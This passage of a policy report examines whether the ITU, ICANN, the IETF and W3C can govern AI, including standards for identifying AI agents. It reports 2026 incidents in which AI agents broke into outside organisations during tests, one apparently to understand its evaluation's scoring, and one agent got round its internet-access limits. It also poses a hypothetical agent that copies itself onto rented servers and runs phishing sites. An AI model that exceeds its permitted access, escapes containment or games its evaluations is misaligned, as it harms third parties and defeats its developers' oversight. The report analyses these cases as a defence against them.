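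A strict reader of Resolution 214 could say that the governance course stretches the ITU's mandate, because a national plan for AI covers far more than telecommunications. The ITU's answer is that its programme rests on several ITU and UN resolutions, not just Resolution 214. That answer is stronger for some activities than for others, such as helping to run the secretariat of the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created. The Assembly also asked the UN Secretary-General to draw on the inter-agency group that the ITU and UNESCO support.

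AGI is a small part of this programme. An academic advisory body is preparing a report for the ITU that will discuss AGI alongside new forms of computing and sustainability. An advisory report does not bind governments, but this one shows that the ITU can take up AGI without a new mandate, as long as it only asks for information.

### The American proposal

Governments sent the Doha conference 287 documents, which included six proposals on Resolution 214. Five came from the African states, the European postal and telecommunications conference, Australia, the Arab states, and, jointly, China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls these five modest. The sixth was Addendum 10 to the main US submission. According to CircleID's summary, it would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation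 and ethics.

The new name came from President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that US government documents would use "super intelligence" from then on because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day, an official emailed staff at the State Department bureau that handles UN bodies, telling them to change every reference in "our documents and positions" and to use "SI" in all remarks, according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. US representatives used the new term at the Security Council the next day. The ITU is a UN agency, so the email probably explains the wording of the proposal for Doha.

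Trump was giving existing AI a name that he thought did it justice, not warning about machines more capable than people. The Korea Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that in the same speech he mocked people who say AI will kill everyone and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. Shortly before, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures because AI might develop faster than people could control it. Neither the United States nor China endorsed that call.

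It is less clear what the second change would remove, because Resolution 214 does not contain the word "concern". It would most likely remove the two mentions of "opportunities and challenges", one in the opening paragraphs and the other in the fourth instruction to the Secretary-General, on advice for developing countries. Without the second mention, officials could still explain how to use AI in a telephone network, but they would have less basis for explaining what could go wrong.

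The third change matters most for the ITU's work. It would put at risk the governance course and the parts of the health programme that deal with ethics. It might also conflict with the General Assembly, whose members want UN agencies to help run the Global Dialogue. Almost all the same governments belong to the ITU. If they accepted the prohibition in Doha, the ITU's Secretary-General would have to decide which of their instructions to follow.

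### The arguments over a ban

CircleID's one-sentence summary does not include Washington's reasons for the prohibition, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct. Resolution 214 never gave the ITU a role in AI governance, and UNESCO and the OECD were working on AI principles before governments adopted the resolution. The United States could therefore see a ban as a way to restore limits it thought it had agreed to in 2022. The European Union has a similar worry about agencies duplicating each other's work.

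Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that when the United States voted against the members of the UN AI Panel, its representative said it would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The ITU gives every state an equal vote, so a large group of governments could push its AI work in a direction that Washington dislikes. A country that writes an ITU standard into law can also keep out foreign products that don't follow it, which is a commercial concern for American companies.

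These are good reasons for keeping the ITU to its mandate but weaker reasons for a ban, because a limit and a ban have different effects on work that is both technical and political. Engineers need standards on the identity of AI agents, for example, so that one company's network can decide whether to trust another company's agent. A regulator could use the same standards to find out which company to fine. The present resolution plainly allows work on these standards because it concerns networks. Under the ban, any government that disliked a standard could object that it supported regulation, and the engineers would have to show that it didn't.

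Europe wanted the ITU to keep to its mandate and continue working with other UN agencies on "trustworthy and human-centric" AI. It also wanted ITU outcomes to be consistent with European AI law. Europe and the United States both wanted a narrow role for the ITU, but only the United States thought this required the agency to leave out ethics.

Developing countries would probably lose most from a ban. A government with no AI specialists can send officials to an ITU course. Without the course, that government might have to rely on advice from the companies it hoped to regulate. Another agency could teach the same course. UNESCO is an obvious choice, since it already works on AI ethics, but somebody would have to pay for the move.

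Civil society groups complain instead that the ITU listens too much to governments and companies. In July 2026 its Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission has no members from civil society or universities and that its mandate is practical, not regulatory. Critics of the commission may dislike the American ban and still not want the ITU to have a larger role in governing AI.

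### One clause under two meanings

The Secretary-General's second instruction covers both "fostering robust telecommunication/ICT ecosystems in order to support AI technologies" and "applying AI technologies to make telecommunications/ICTs more efficient". If "super intelligence" replaced "AI", the instruction would cover fostering ecosystems to support super intelligence technologies and applying those technologies to make telecommunications/ICTs more efficient.

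If "super intelligence" is another name for AI, the clause covers the same projects as before. The ITU continues to help countries build networks that can carry AI services, and its engineers continue to study software that moves traffic away from a crowded mobile mast.

In the literature on AI risk, "superintelligence" means systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Under that meaning, the second half of the clause covers neither traffic software nor anything else until somebody builds a superintelligence. The first half becomes an instruction to prepare the world's networks to support one. The ITU would lose a basis for most of its present AI work and gain a duty towards a technology that many researchers fear people could not control.

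If the prohibition also used the new term, its effect would reverse in a similar way depending on the term's meaning. If "super intelligence" were a synonym for AI, the prohibition would stop the ITU from working on the ethics of today's medical AI. In the stricter sense, it would allow that work but stop the ITU from helping to govern superintelligence. Together, the two clauses would then require the ITU to help prepare for superintelligence but forbid it from helping to control the technology, which probably nobody intended.

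Delegates would almost certainly have read "super intelligence" as a synonym for "artificial intelligence" at first. They knew where the new term came from, and the resolution's first clause directs the ITU to "continue" its work, which makes sense only if the work already exists. Problems could arise later, because the standards and development resolutions would still refer to "artificial intelligence", and lawyers often assume that different terms have different meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a May 2026 briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, also separates narrow AI, AGI and artificial superintelligence as three forms of the technology. An official who learned the term there could reasonably think a resolution on "super intelligence" was about artificial superintelligence.

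A one-sentence definition would remove most of the ambiguity. If the resolution defined "super intelligence" as what earlier ITU texts called artificial intelligence, the United States could have its preferred name and the ITU's engineers could continue their work unchanged. The definition would not affect the prohibition, which is the more serious part of the proposal under either meaning.

### What governments agreed in Doha

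The three-week conference, attended by 179 member states, ended on 27 November 2026. IT-Online reports that they reached consensus on the ITU's priorities. On AI, they agreed to promote its "secure and interoperable use", to support international AI standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient networks, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) gives much the same account and adds that the conference approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031.

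IT-Online's summary gives no revised wording for Resolution 214 and does not mention the American proposal, so it is unclear which of the three changes survived, if any. The summary uses "AI" throughout, which is slight evidence that governments kept the old name, though a press summary might use the familiar term even if the resolution did not. It also does not mention governance, regulation or ethics. Governments may have accepted a ban, or rejected it and left the text as it was in 2022, when it did not mention those subjects either.

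Two of the summary's other priorities, efficient networks and help for developing countries, were already in Resolution 214. Security and international AI standards get more emphasis than in the 2022 instructions, which suits the work on identifying AI agents. No priority on the list concerns AI that escapes human control, and supporting standards for AI in networks would be a very indirect way of dealing with it.

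How officials apply these priorities will depend partly on the Council. The United States, China, India, France and Germany all won seats for 2027–2030, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) reports. Governments that disagreed in Doha over the ITU's AI work will therefore also oversee that work.

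## ICANN: a mission written to stay narrow

Unlike the IGF and the ITU, ICANN has contracts that private companies must obey to stay in their line of business. Someone who wanted an Internet body to enforce a rule about AI, rather than just discuss or recommend one, would therefore probably try ICANN first. But its bylaws, by design, leave very little room for this.

### What ICANN controls

When someone types example.org into a browser, the look-up works from right to left. The root shows which organisation, called a registry, keeps the list of names for .org, and that list shows where to find example.org. Registrars sell names to the public and enter them in the registry's list. ICANN coordinates what goes into the root, so it decides who runs each generic ending, such as .com or .org. It also hands out large blocks of network addresses to regional registries and keeps lists of technical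 values for the bodies that write Internet protocols.

For generic endings, ICANN signs an agreement with each registry and accredits each registrar. These companies promise to follow policies that ICANN's community adopts later, provided the policies fall within an agreed list of topics called the "picket fence". A registrar can therefore acquire new duties without signing another contract. If the registrar ignores them, ICANN can declare it in breach and eventually end its accreditation, which stops it from selling those names. Registrars pass many of the rules on to their customers, so ICANN has some influence over millions of website owners with whom it has no contract. It has much less power over country endings such as .de and .ke, whose registries mostly follow local law and their own rules.

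### The mission clause

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) open with its mission, "to ensure the stable and secure operation of the Internet's unique identifier systems". The rest of Section 1.1 sets out what the mission includes and excludes.

| Part of Section 1.1 | What it provides | Consequence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Lists ICANN's jobs: names in the root and policy for generic endings, the root servers, the highest level of network numbers, and lists of protocol values | AI is not on the list |
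| (b) | ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission" | A subject's importance does not give ICANN a role in it |
| (c) | ICANN may not regulate services that use the identifiers, or the content those services carry, outside the express scope of (a) | A rule on how companies build or run AI models would almost certainly break this |
| (d)(ii) | Nobody may challenge contract terms that date from October 2016 as beyond the mission | A new contract term on AI would lack this protection |
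| (d)(iv) | ICANN may make and enforce agreements, including public interest commitments, "in service of its Mission" | A registry's consent does not widen the mission |

Under part (a), even a policy on domain names must meet two conditions. It must address an issue for which a common solution is "reasonably necessary" to keep the domain name system open, interoperable, resilient, secure or stable. ICANN's community must also have developed the policy from the bottom up, by consensus, so the board could not announce an AI policy on its own, however urgent the danger seemed.

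Part (c) defines "regulate" as imposing rules and restrictions. The services it protects include almost everything people do online, from a chatbot on a website to the server through which an AI agent takes orders, because almost every online service uses a domain name or a network address. If ICANN required AI companies to pass a safety test to keep their domain names, it would be regulating their services. The ban has an exception for rules within the express scope of part (a), so ICANN may adopt a naming policy that happens to restrict a service, but it can't use the exception to regulate services under the label of a naming policy.

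### Why the community wrote the limits

Until 2016 the US government had oversight of ICANN that no other government had. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, this rested mainly on ICANN's contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to the global Internet community. Brett Schaefer told a US Senate committee that NTIA had ruled out any handover that would threaten the Internet's security and openness, undermine the bottom-up process, or put a government-led or intergovernmental organisation in NTIA's place.

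ICANN's community then had to decide what would restrain ICANN once the contract ended. In *Annex 05* (2016), CCWG-Accountability, a working group from across that community, began by asking to whom ICANN is accountable and for what. It answered the second question by recommending "enumerated" powers, meaning that ICANN has no authority over anything its bylaws don't mention. The group thought the existing 2003 text didn't make clear how far ICANN's policy authority reached and gave its decision-makers too much discretion.

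The community had the most leverage before the handover, so CCWG-Accountability wanted the essential safeguards in place, or at least firmly promised, by then. The community could then add others later even if ICANN's management resisted. A narrow mission also made ICANN less attractive to capture. As long as the limits held, a government or company would gain less by controlling a body that may only coordinate identifiers than by controlling one with general authority over the Internet.

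The working group proposed a flat ban on ICANN regulating services and content. An alternative draft in ICANN's files would only have barred ICANN from using its contracts with registries and registrars to impose terms beyond its mission. The final text applies to any method of regulation, not just contracts, but adds the exception for matters within part (a). Much of the later argument over online abuse has been about how far that exception goes.

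The mission is a Fundamental Bylaw, which the board can't change alone. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) describes how such a change works. The board approved amendments to two articles on 3 May 2026, but the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's main groups exercise their legal powers over it, also had to approve them. The organisation that represents the regional address registries gave its support on 8 July. Those amendments dealt with reviews of a technical function, and an amendment that gave ICANN a role in AI safety would surely meet far more opposition.

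The working group expected ICANN's powers to evolve, but only through deliberate changes that the community supported. People who want ICANN to take up AI can therefore propose an amendment, though ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025) acknowledges that the community has no single defined process for doing so. An open amendment process would at least show whether the community agreed. If ICANN instead stretched the existing wording to cover AI, it would bypass the vote that the 2016 reforms were meant to guarantee.

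### Neutrality and legal cover

The strongest argument against stretching ICANN's mission holds even if AI could be extremely dangerous. Suppose ICANN agreed to withhold domain names from companies that refused to have their most advanced models tested. A government that wanted to suppress gambling, pirated films or its political opponents could then ask for the same help. Today ICANN can refuse such requests on the grounds that it doesn't use domain names to enforce other people's policies. After making an exception for AI, it would have to explain why each new cause was less deserving, and its board members weren't chosen to make that kind of decision.

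Governments that lost those arguments could tell networks in their countries to use a different root. The same name might then lead to different places in different countries, which ICANN exists to prevent. ICANN's control over the root is valuable because everyone uses the same one. They use it partly because they trust ICANN not to turn it against them, so ICANN could lose its power if it did. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru ending, and ICANN refused on grounds of neutrality. After refusing to make an exception during a war, ICANN could hardly justify making one to punish an AI company for skipping a test.

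ICANN would also have little legal protection. A government regulator that closed a dangerous laboratory could cite a statute, but ICANN's bylaws state that it has no regulatory authority from any government. It relies on contracts instead. Some applicants for new domain endings offer to add extra promises to their contracts, called registry voluntary commitments. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reports that ICANN's board and lawyers feared commitments restricting content might be unenforceable and lead to lawsuits. ICANN proposed to enforce them only after an outside auditor or monitor had found a breach. Registries and registrars replied that such commitments didn't belong in the contracts.

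In those cases the registry had volunteered. A compulsory rule on AI would be harder to defend. It would differ materially from the contracts of October 2016, so it would not share their immunity from challenge. An affected company could claim in an Independent Review Process that ICANN had exceeded its mission. Those reviews can be very slow, as the exchange over ICANN as a model for AI governance showed, so ICANN's authority might be in doubt for years.

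### The comparison with domain abuse

ICANN already has rules against some harmful uses of domain names, despite the neutrality argument that one exception will lead to many. Its contracts require registries and registrars to act on good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware or a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control remotely). ICANN is considering stronger rules. *ICANN85 Readout* (2026), from the German Internet industry association eco, reports that ICANN launched the first of several planned policy processes on abuse at its March meeting in Mumbai, to consider whether registrars should have to investigate other domains tied to an account that someone has used for malicious registrations. If ICANN can make registrars act against phishing, it is fair to ask why it can't make them act against an AI agent that has escaped its developer.

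The answer depends on what the domain name contributes to the harm. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, describes how scammers register names that imitate banks and government agencies because people trust a familiar address. Botnets also use names to find the computers that control them. In both cases, taking away the name removes part of the means of attack, and ICANN can justify doing so without a policy on banking. An untested AI model, by contrast, is equally dangerous under a different name or with no name at all, so taking away its developer's domain name would only punish the developer.

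This distinction is helpful but imperfect, because somebody usually has to look at the page to tell a fake bank from a real one, and the page is content. ICANN handles this by defining abuse narrowly, but the Stimson Center reports that some think the definition leaves serious gaps in dealing with scams. Others fear that a wider role would lead to censorship and politicise a technical body. The proposal discussed in Mumbai raised concerns about privacy and collateral damage, even though few people would defend phishing.

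ICANN has kept a narrow rule against abuse without losing the common root, which weakens the claim that any restriction would destroy its neutrality. But the rule has survived partly because it is narrow and most governments dislike phishing, whereas they disagree about which AI systems are too dangerous to run. The precedent therefore supports acting against an AI agent that uses domain names for phishing, but not against one just because it is out of control.

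### What ICANN's community discussed in 2026

On 27 February 2026, Roberto Gaetano raised AI governance on the mailing list of At-Large, the part of ICANN's community that represents individual Internet users. A public statement by Anthropic about the US Department of War prompted his message. Gaetano (2026) wrote that whether anyone should govern AI's development and deployment was "probably not really in the scope of ICANN". But he thought the question was relevant to whether anyone should govern the Internet, to which ICANN had been a partial answer, and said that it affected people who use modern technology.

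Only two people replied in the thread. One thanked him, and Wolfgang Kleinwächter asked if anyone knew someone at Anthropic who could join a panel on autonomous weapons. Nobody proposed that ICANN do anything about AI. Such a short exchange is poor evidence of what the wider community thinks, but Gaetano's position is sensible. People in ICANN can learn from a subject that is relevant to them, or speak about it elsewhere, without making it ICANN's responsibility.

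ICANN's staff drew a similar boundary in May, when Elizabeth Oluoch said in the *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026) that proposals to bring AI into the ITU's telecommunications treaty did not touch on ICANN's remit. She still wanted ICANN to watch the treaty, because governments that reopened it for other reasons might add provisions on the Internet.

The meetings dealt with AI mostly as a cause of domain abuse. In Mumbai on 9 March, a member of ICANN's security committee spoke at the *ISPCP Outreach Session* (2026), a meeting for Internet providers, about where AI might help people attack or defend each part of the domain name system. The next day, at the *Joint Session* (2026) between the board and commercial groups, Mason Cole, who chairs the business users' group, warned that AI would make abuse worse. He contrasted attacks that take hours or days with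 ICANN policies that take years. The policy process launched in Mumbai was not due to finish until late 2027. ICANN's procedures are slow because they give many groups a chance to object. This is useful when the community is writing rules for everyone's domain names, but it would be a serious weakness in dealing with a runaway AI.

The June meeting in Seville gave the subject more prominence. ICANN (2026) scheduled two community-led plenary sessions, one of them on AI and domain abuse. According to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026), AI's role in abuse had never been on a meeting's main agenda. Afterwards, eco's *ICANN86 Readout* (2026) reported that participants wanted to monitor developments before considering new policy. This caution was reasonable because the existing rules already cover phishing, even if criminals use AI to produce more of it. ICANN may need faster enforcement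 more than it needs a definition of AI.

Governments, which advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), have also shown interest in AI. The GAC briefing *DNS for Digital Identity* notes that the committee's 2025/26 plan includes AI among new technologies that might affect Internet identifiers. The committee can study those effects without any change to ICANN's mission.

ICANN also has authority over the use of AI in its own meetings. In March, Palage (2026) objected to ICANN's ban on AI agents in online sessions and asked for a waiver for participants with disabilities, because an agent could help them take part. ICANN clearly has the right to decide this. The dispute is small, but it could matter for a body that makes policy by consensus, since participants might eventually struggle to tell how many people the comments they received represented.

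### Suspending an uncontrolled agent's domain names

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers and its developer can no longer stop it. It has registered 40 domain names, 35 of them under generic top-level domains. Of those 35, 25 imitate banks and collect passwords, and the other 10 lead to a legitimate translation service whose income pays for the servers. The remaining five names are under a country-code top-level domain. A government asks ICANN to suspend all 40.

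ICANN can't suspend individual domain names directly, because it doesn't keep the lists that contain them. It could act only through the root, by trying to remove a whole ending such as .com, along with every innocent website that uses it. Section 2.2 of the bylaws forbids ICANN to act as a registry or registrar in competition with the companies it oversees. The section allows ICANN to protect the Internet's "operational stability" if a registry or registrar fails financially or in some "other emergency". An agent that attacked the root servers might create such an emergency, but one that robbed bank customers probably would not. The exception lifts only the restriction in Section 2.2, so ICANN would still have to stay within its mission.

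The 25 fake bank addresses are the easy part, because registrars must act on phishing whether a person or a machine is responsible. The government can send them its evidence, and if a registrar ignored good evidence, ICANN could enforce its contract. Nobody would have to prove that the agent was intelligent, dangerous or beyond its developer's control.

The ten translation addresses are a much harder case. The agent behind them is alarming, but the names aren't deceiving anyone or directing an attack. An order from ICANN to suspend them would restrict a service because of who or what was running it, which part (c) bars. Section 2.3 also forbids singling out a party without "substantial and reasonable cause", so ICANN would have to explain why it was treating these names differently from those of any other translation business. A runaway AI might well be a substantial cause, but satisfying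 Section 2.3 would not give ICANN a power that its mission leaves out.

The registrar has more freedom. It could suspend the ten names under its own terms of service, for instance if the agent had paid with stolen money or given a false identity. The registry might be able to act under its own rules. A court with jurisdiction over either company could order a suspension, and the company could cite the order if the customer, or someone claiming to be the customer, sued. For the five names under the country's ending, the government would have to approach the national registry or a court there. In all these cases, ICANN might help most by directing the government to the right people to ask.

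New policies might help a little with the fake banks. If registrars had to check associated domains, a report about one fake bank could lead them to the other 24, provided the agent had used one account. An agent that spread its registrations over many accounts and registrars would still be difficult to track. An agent could also generate thousands of names automatically, as botnets already do, so that some survived every round of suspensions. webhosting.today reports that ICANN's working group is considering whether to address this outside the full policy process, which would be faster.

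Suspending all 40 names would protect some bank customers and might briefly cut the agent's income, but it would not switch off any servers or delete any copies of the model. A domain name only helps people and programs find an address, so the agent could use the address directly, register another name or communicate through somebody else's website. To stop the agent, people would have to find the servers and get their owners to shut them down, and keep doing so as long as any copy could move.

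## The IETF and W3C: technical standards and AI agents that act online

ICANN can enforce its rules but has almost no authority over AI. The IETF and the W3C can write standards for almost anything programs do over the network, but they can't make anyone use them. People in both organizations are now working on standards for AI agents, the part of AI that depends most on Internet protocols. In 2026, agents broke into outside systems during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and these incidents give some evidence of what a good standard could have changed.

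### How a voluntary standard takes effect

An IETF standard begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, so a draft may represent only its authors. Drafts such as *AIPF* (2026) carry a notice that they are valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". Supporters of a new subject usually hold a "Birds of a Feather" session to find out whether there is enough agreement and energy, and a tight enough scope, to form a working group (IETF, 2026). A working group seeks rough consensus, which depends on whether it has dealt with the objections rather than on a count of votes. After a last call for comments and a review by the IETF's steering group, the IETF publishes the standard in its RFC series.

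The W3C works in a similar way, but it wants evidence that programmers can implement a standard before it gives final approval. People outside its member organisations can join W3C community groups, but these groups' reports are not W3C standards.

A published standard has no effect until programmers build it into software, and companies are free not to do so. They may adopt it because their products need to connect with others or because large customers press them to. The companies concerned also often help develop the standards, which makes adoption more likely but gives them a large say in the content. According to IETF (2026) slides, 53% of participants come from industry, 22% from academia, 9% from civil society and 8% from government.

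A standard for respecting other people's wishes is much weaker than one for exchanging messages, because a company can ignore the first without losing any connections and may benefit from doing so.

### Preferences about the use of Web content

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which began in January 2025, is writing a standard that relies on companies to comply voluntarily. A newspaper could use it to say that search engines may show its articles but AI companies may not train models on them. It could send this statement with each page or put it in robots.txt, the file websites have long used to ask crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to stay away from certain content.

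The group expected to finish in 2025. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts that several participants raised basic objections when the group asked for final comments that September. One objection was that AI is a technique rather than a purpose, so a publisher who forbids its use on a page is acting somewhat like one who forbids programs written in Python, and may block translation and search along with training. The editors proposed that publishers instead state preferences about purposes, such as training a foundation model or showing verbatim excerpts with a link in search results. The proposal did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 the group had removed the disputed terms on search and AI output from its drafts, according to IETF meeting notes.

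The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the working group's deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026. The August 2026 draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still warned that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus. IETF records show that the companion draft, on attaching preferences to pages, had expired by late July.

Even a finished standard would be voluntary. The group's charter, on the IETF site, excludes enforcement, crawler authentication and audits of AI training. CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* points out that publishers' protection will depend on whether AI companies respect the standard or a law requires them to.

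The standard has little to do with runaway AI because it covers what goes into a model, not what the model does afterwards. But the group's trouble with definitions is a useful warning. It worked for months on a vocabulary organised around "AI" before participants objected that the word described a tool. Anyone writing a standard for superintelligent systems would have even more trouble defining them, because two programs of very different ability can send identical requests. A protocol can only deal with what appears in the exchange, such as who signed a message, what the sender is requesting and whether the sender's permission has expired.

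### Identifying and connecting agents

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the two organisations' AI work than one might expect. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, for example, works on a problem that the preferences group left out: how a website can tell whose crawler or agent is visiting. At present, a program can identify itself by any name. With cryptographic authentication, the operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key, but not that the agent is behaving well or that its operator still controls it.

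Agents that act for people need permission as well as proof of identity. An agent may prove that it belongs to a well-known travel company and still have no right to charge a customer's card. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describe in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* how to handle permission with existing protocols, and propose no new ones. The existing protocols include OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account on another service without learning the password.

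An AI agent has to find another before the two can work together, and several proposals would use the domain name system (DNS) for this. Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS* (2026) describes one from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. An organisation publishes a record for each of its agents under its own domain name, stating where the agent is and which protocol it uses. A chain of digital signatures from the DNS root to that record lets other agents check that nobody has altered the record.

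Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes rival proposals from Verisign, which runs .com, and Identity Digital, another large registry operator. Identity Digital's version, DNSid, would tie an agent to a responsible organisation and keep the link traceable after the keys or the domain's owner changed. Registries would gain commercially if every agent needed a domain name, and CircleID reports that 13 applicants want to run a new .agent ending. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the registries' claims closely, though DNSid does address a real gap.

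In July the IETF held a session called DAWN in Vienna on agent discovery. Participants disagreed about how far discovery should reach, according to the minutes. Jonathan Rosenberg thought discovery across the whole Internet was unsolvable, so he wanted to exclude it and work on finding agents inside a single organisation. Another session, on Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC), explored gateways that would pass requests between agents and apply an organisation's policies to them.

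The broadest proposal, agentproto, would let several agents keep track of a shared task as it passes between companies. Its supporters gave the example of a traveller telling an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Every agent involved has to receive the instruction, which present protocols don't handle well. About 200 people gave their views on the proposal in Vienna on 23 July. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, reports the shows of hands. Participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51, but said by 124 to 38 that its initial scope was not correct. Only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, while 28 were not and 40 had no opinion. This is the most worrying result for a voluntary standard, although it is hard to commit to implementing protocols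 that have not yet been designed.

Some objections in Vienna would matter greatly if an agent ran out of control. Pamela Dingle said that starting a session between agents is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote the DNSid draft, pointed out that credentials expire, but an audit is of little use unless someone can establish who was responsible for the agent. Altanai Bisht objected that the draft charter put agents' "behavioral security" entirely out of scope. She wanted the protocol at least to give applications signals to help them detect misuse.

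The W3C has done less on agents. A W3C talk in September 2025 pointed to WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that would let websites offer their functions directly to agents, which would otherwise have to use pages designed for people. In March 2026, *Standards landscape and liaisons activities* (Gandon, 2026) set out a plan to identify missing specifications and coordinate with the IETF. The mailing list of the W3C's community group on agent protocols had only four messages in February 2026, two of them cancelling meetings (*public-agentprotocol@w3.org from February 2026*, 2026).

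| Work | What it would do | Latest status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Let websites verify who operates a crawler or agent | A working group, still developing its standards in October, according to Flanagan |
| Agent authentication guidance (IETF) | Apply existing identity and permission standards to agents | A working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and its own version had replaced it by September |
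| Agentproto (IETF) | Keep track of a task shared by several agents | No charter at the time of the July session; the chairs took the disputed scope back to a mailing list |
| DAWN (IETF) | Let agents find one another | No working group by September, Domain Brief reports; participants were still discussing the charter |
| DMSC (IETF) | Connect agents through gateways | An exploratory session in July, not meant to form a group |
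| DNS-AID and Agent Name Service (Linux Foundation) | Publish and verify agents through domain names | DNS-AID has working code; the foundation took in Agent Name Service on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) |
| Agent protocols (W3C) | Connect agents with websites and one another | Community discussion and early proposals, no finished standard |

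The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, the protocols developers already use most, also belong to the Linux Foundation. The chairs of agentproto told the Vienna session that an IETF group could coordinate with that work but not direct it. The IETF may therefore supply parts for systems whose overall design others have decided.

### What a standard could have changed in the 2026 incidents

At least two leading laboratories lost track of agents that then reached outside systems without authorisation. One intrusion, at Hugging Face, took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken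 part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its Internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run.

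OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the intrusion ended. A standard for signing automated traffic might have shortened that delay, because Hugging Face could have identified the source if all of OpenAI's automated traffic had carried signatures. But these agents had obtained Internet access without permission, and an agent that bypasses its approved route to the network probably bypasses the signing system too. Signatures therefore work best on agents that are still under control, though they could help indirectly with others. Once most legitimate agents sign their requests, websites have better reason to suspect agents that don't.

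However, suspicion of unsigned traffic may also fall on small researchers and people who want to stay anonymous. A CircleID article argues that private companies that filter traffic for websites increasingly decide which requests get through. Web Bot Auth could increase their influence if websites let them decide which signatures to trust.

Authentication would probably have done little to stop the intrusion, since intruders enter without permission. It could have helped more in September. If the chatbot had accepted only agents with a verifiable operator, the company running the chatbot might have refused the request or alerted OpenAI. Narrow permissions would also limit the damage when an agent misuses access someone gave it. The proposal *Agent Communication Protocols* on the IETF's site includes access tokens tied to the specific operations a user has allowed. An agent with a token for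 reading a calendar could not use it to make a payment.

Reporting between operators is the most promising area, and it has received less attention than discovery. A company that finds a stranger's agent in its systems needs to be able to reach someone who can shut the agent down, at any hour. The IETF has already dealt with a simpler case. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) defines a small file that lists whom to contact about a website's security flaws. A similar record for agents could list someone with the authority to stop them, and DNSid's lasting link to an owner would help keep that record accurate.

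However, a file can't force a laboratory to respond or to admit that the agent was its own. In another CircleID article, a former pilot argues that AI needs confidential incident reporting combined with public learning, as aviation has. That would require a trusted institution, which engineers can't create by agreeing on a format.

The causes lay mostly with the developers. OpenAI decided how to isolate its agents, who would watch them and when to intervene, and Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. This suggests that the cause was the design of the test and perhaps the agents' training, which a network protocol cannot change. All these incidents happened during testing or training, so delaying a model's release to customers would not have prevented them either. Better standards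 might have led to faster identification and warning, but the breaches would probably still have occurred. Standards would help even less against the more capable systems that some forecasters expect, if those systems learned to use false identities or avoid checks.

### The precedent of mass surveillance

The IETF has treated a large political problem as a technical one before. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed how much Internet traffic the US National Security Agency and its partners were collecting. The IETF discussed this at its November meeting, and in May 2014 it published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) as RFC 7258. "Attack" is used here as a technical term for defeating the intentions of people who are communicating, without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because engineers can't design a protocol that keeps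 criminals out and lets well-meaning governments listen.

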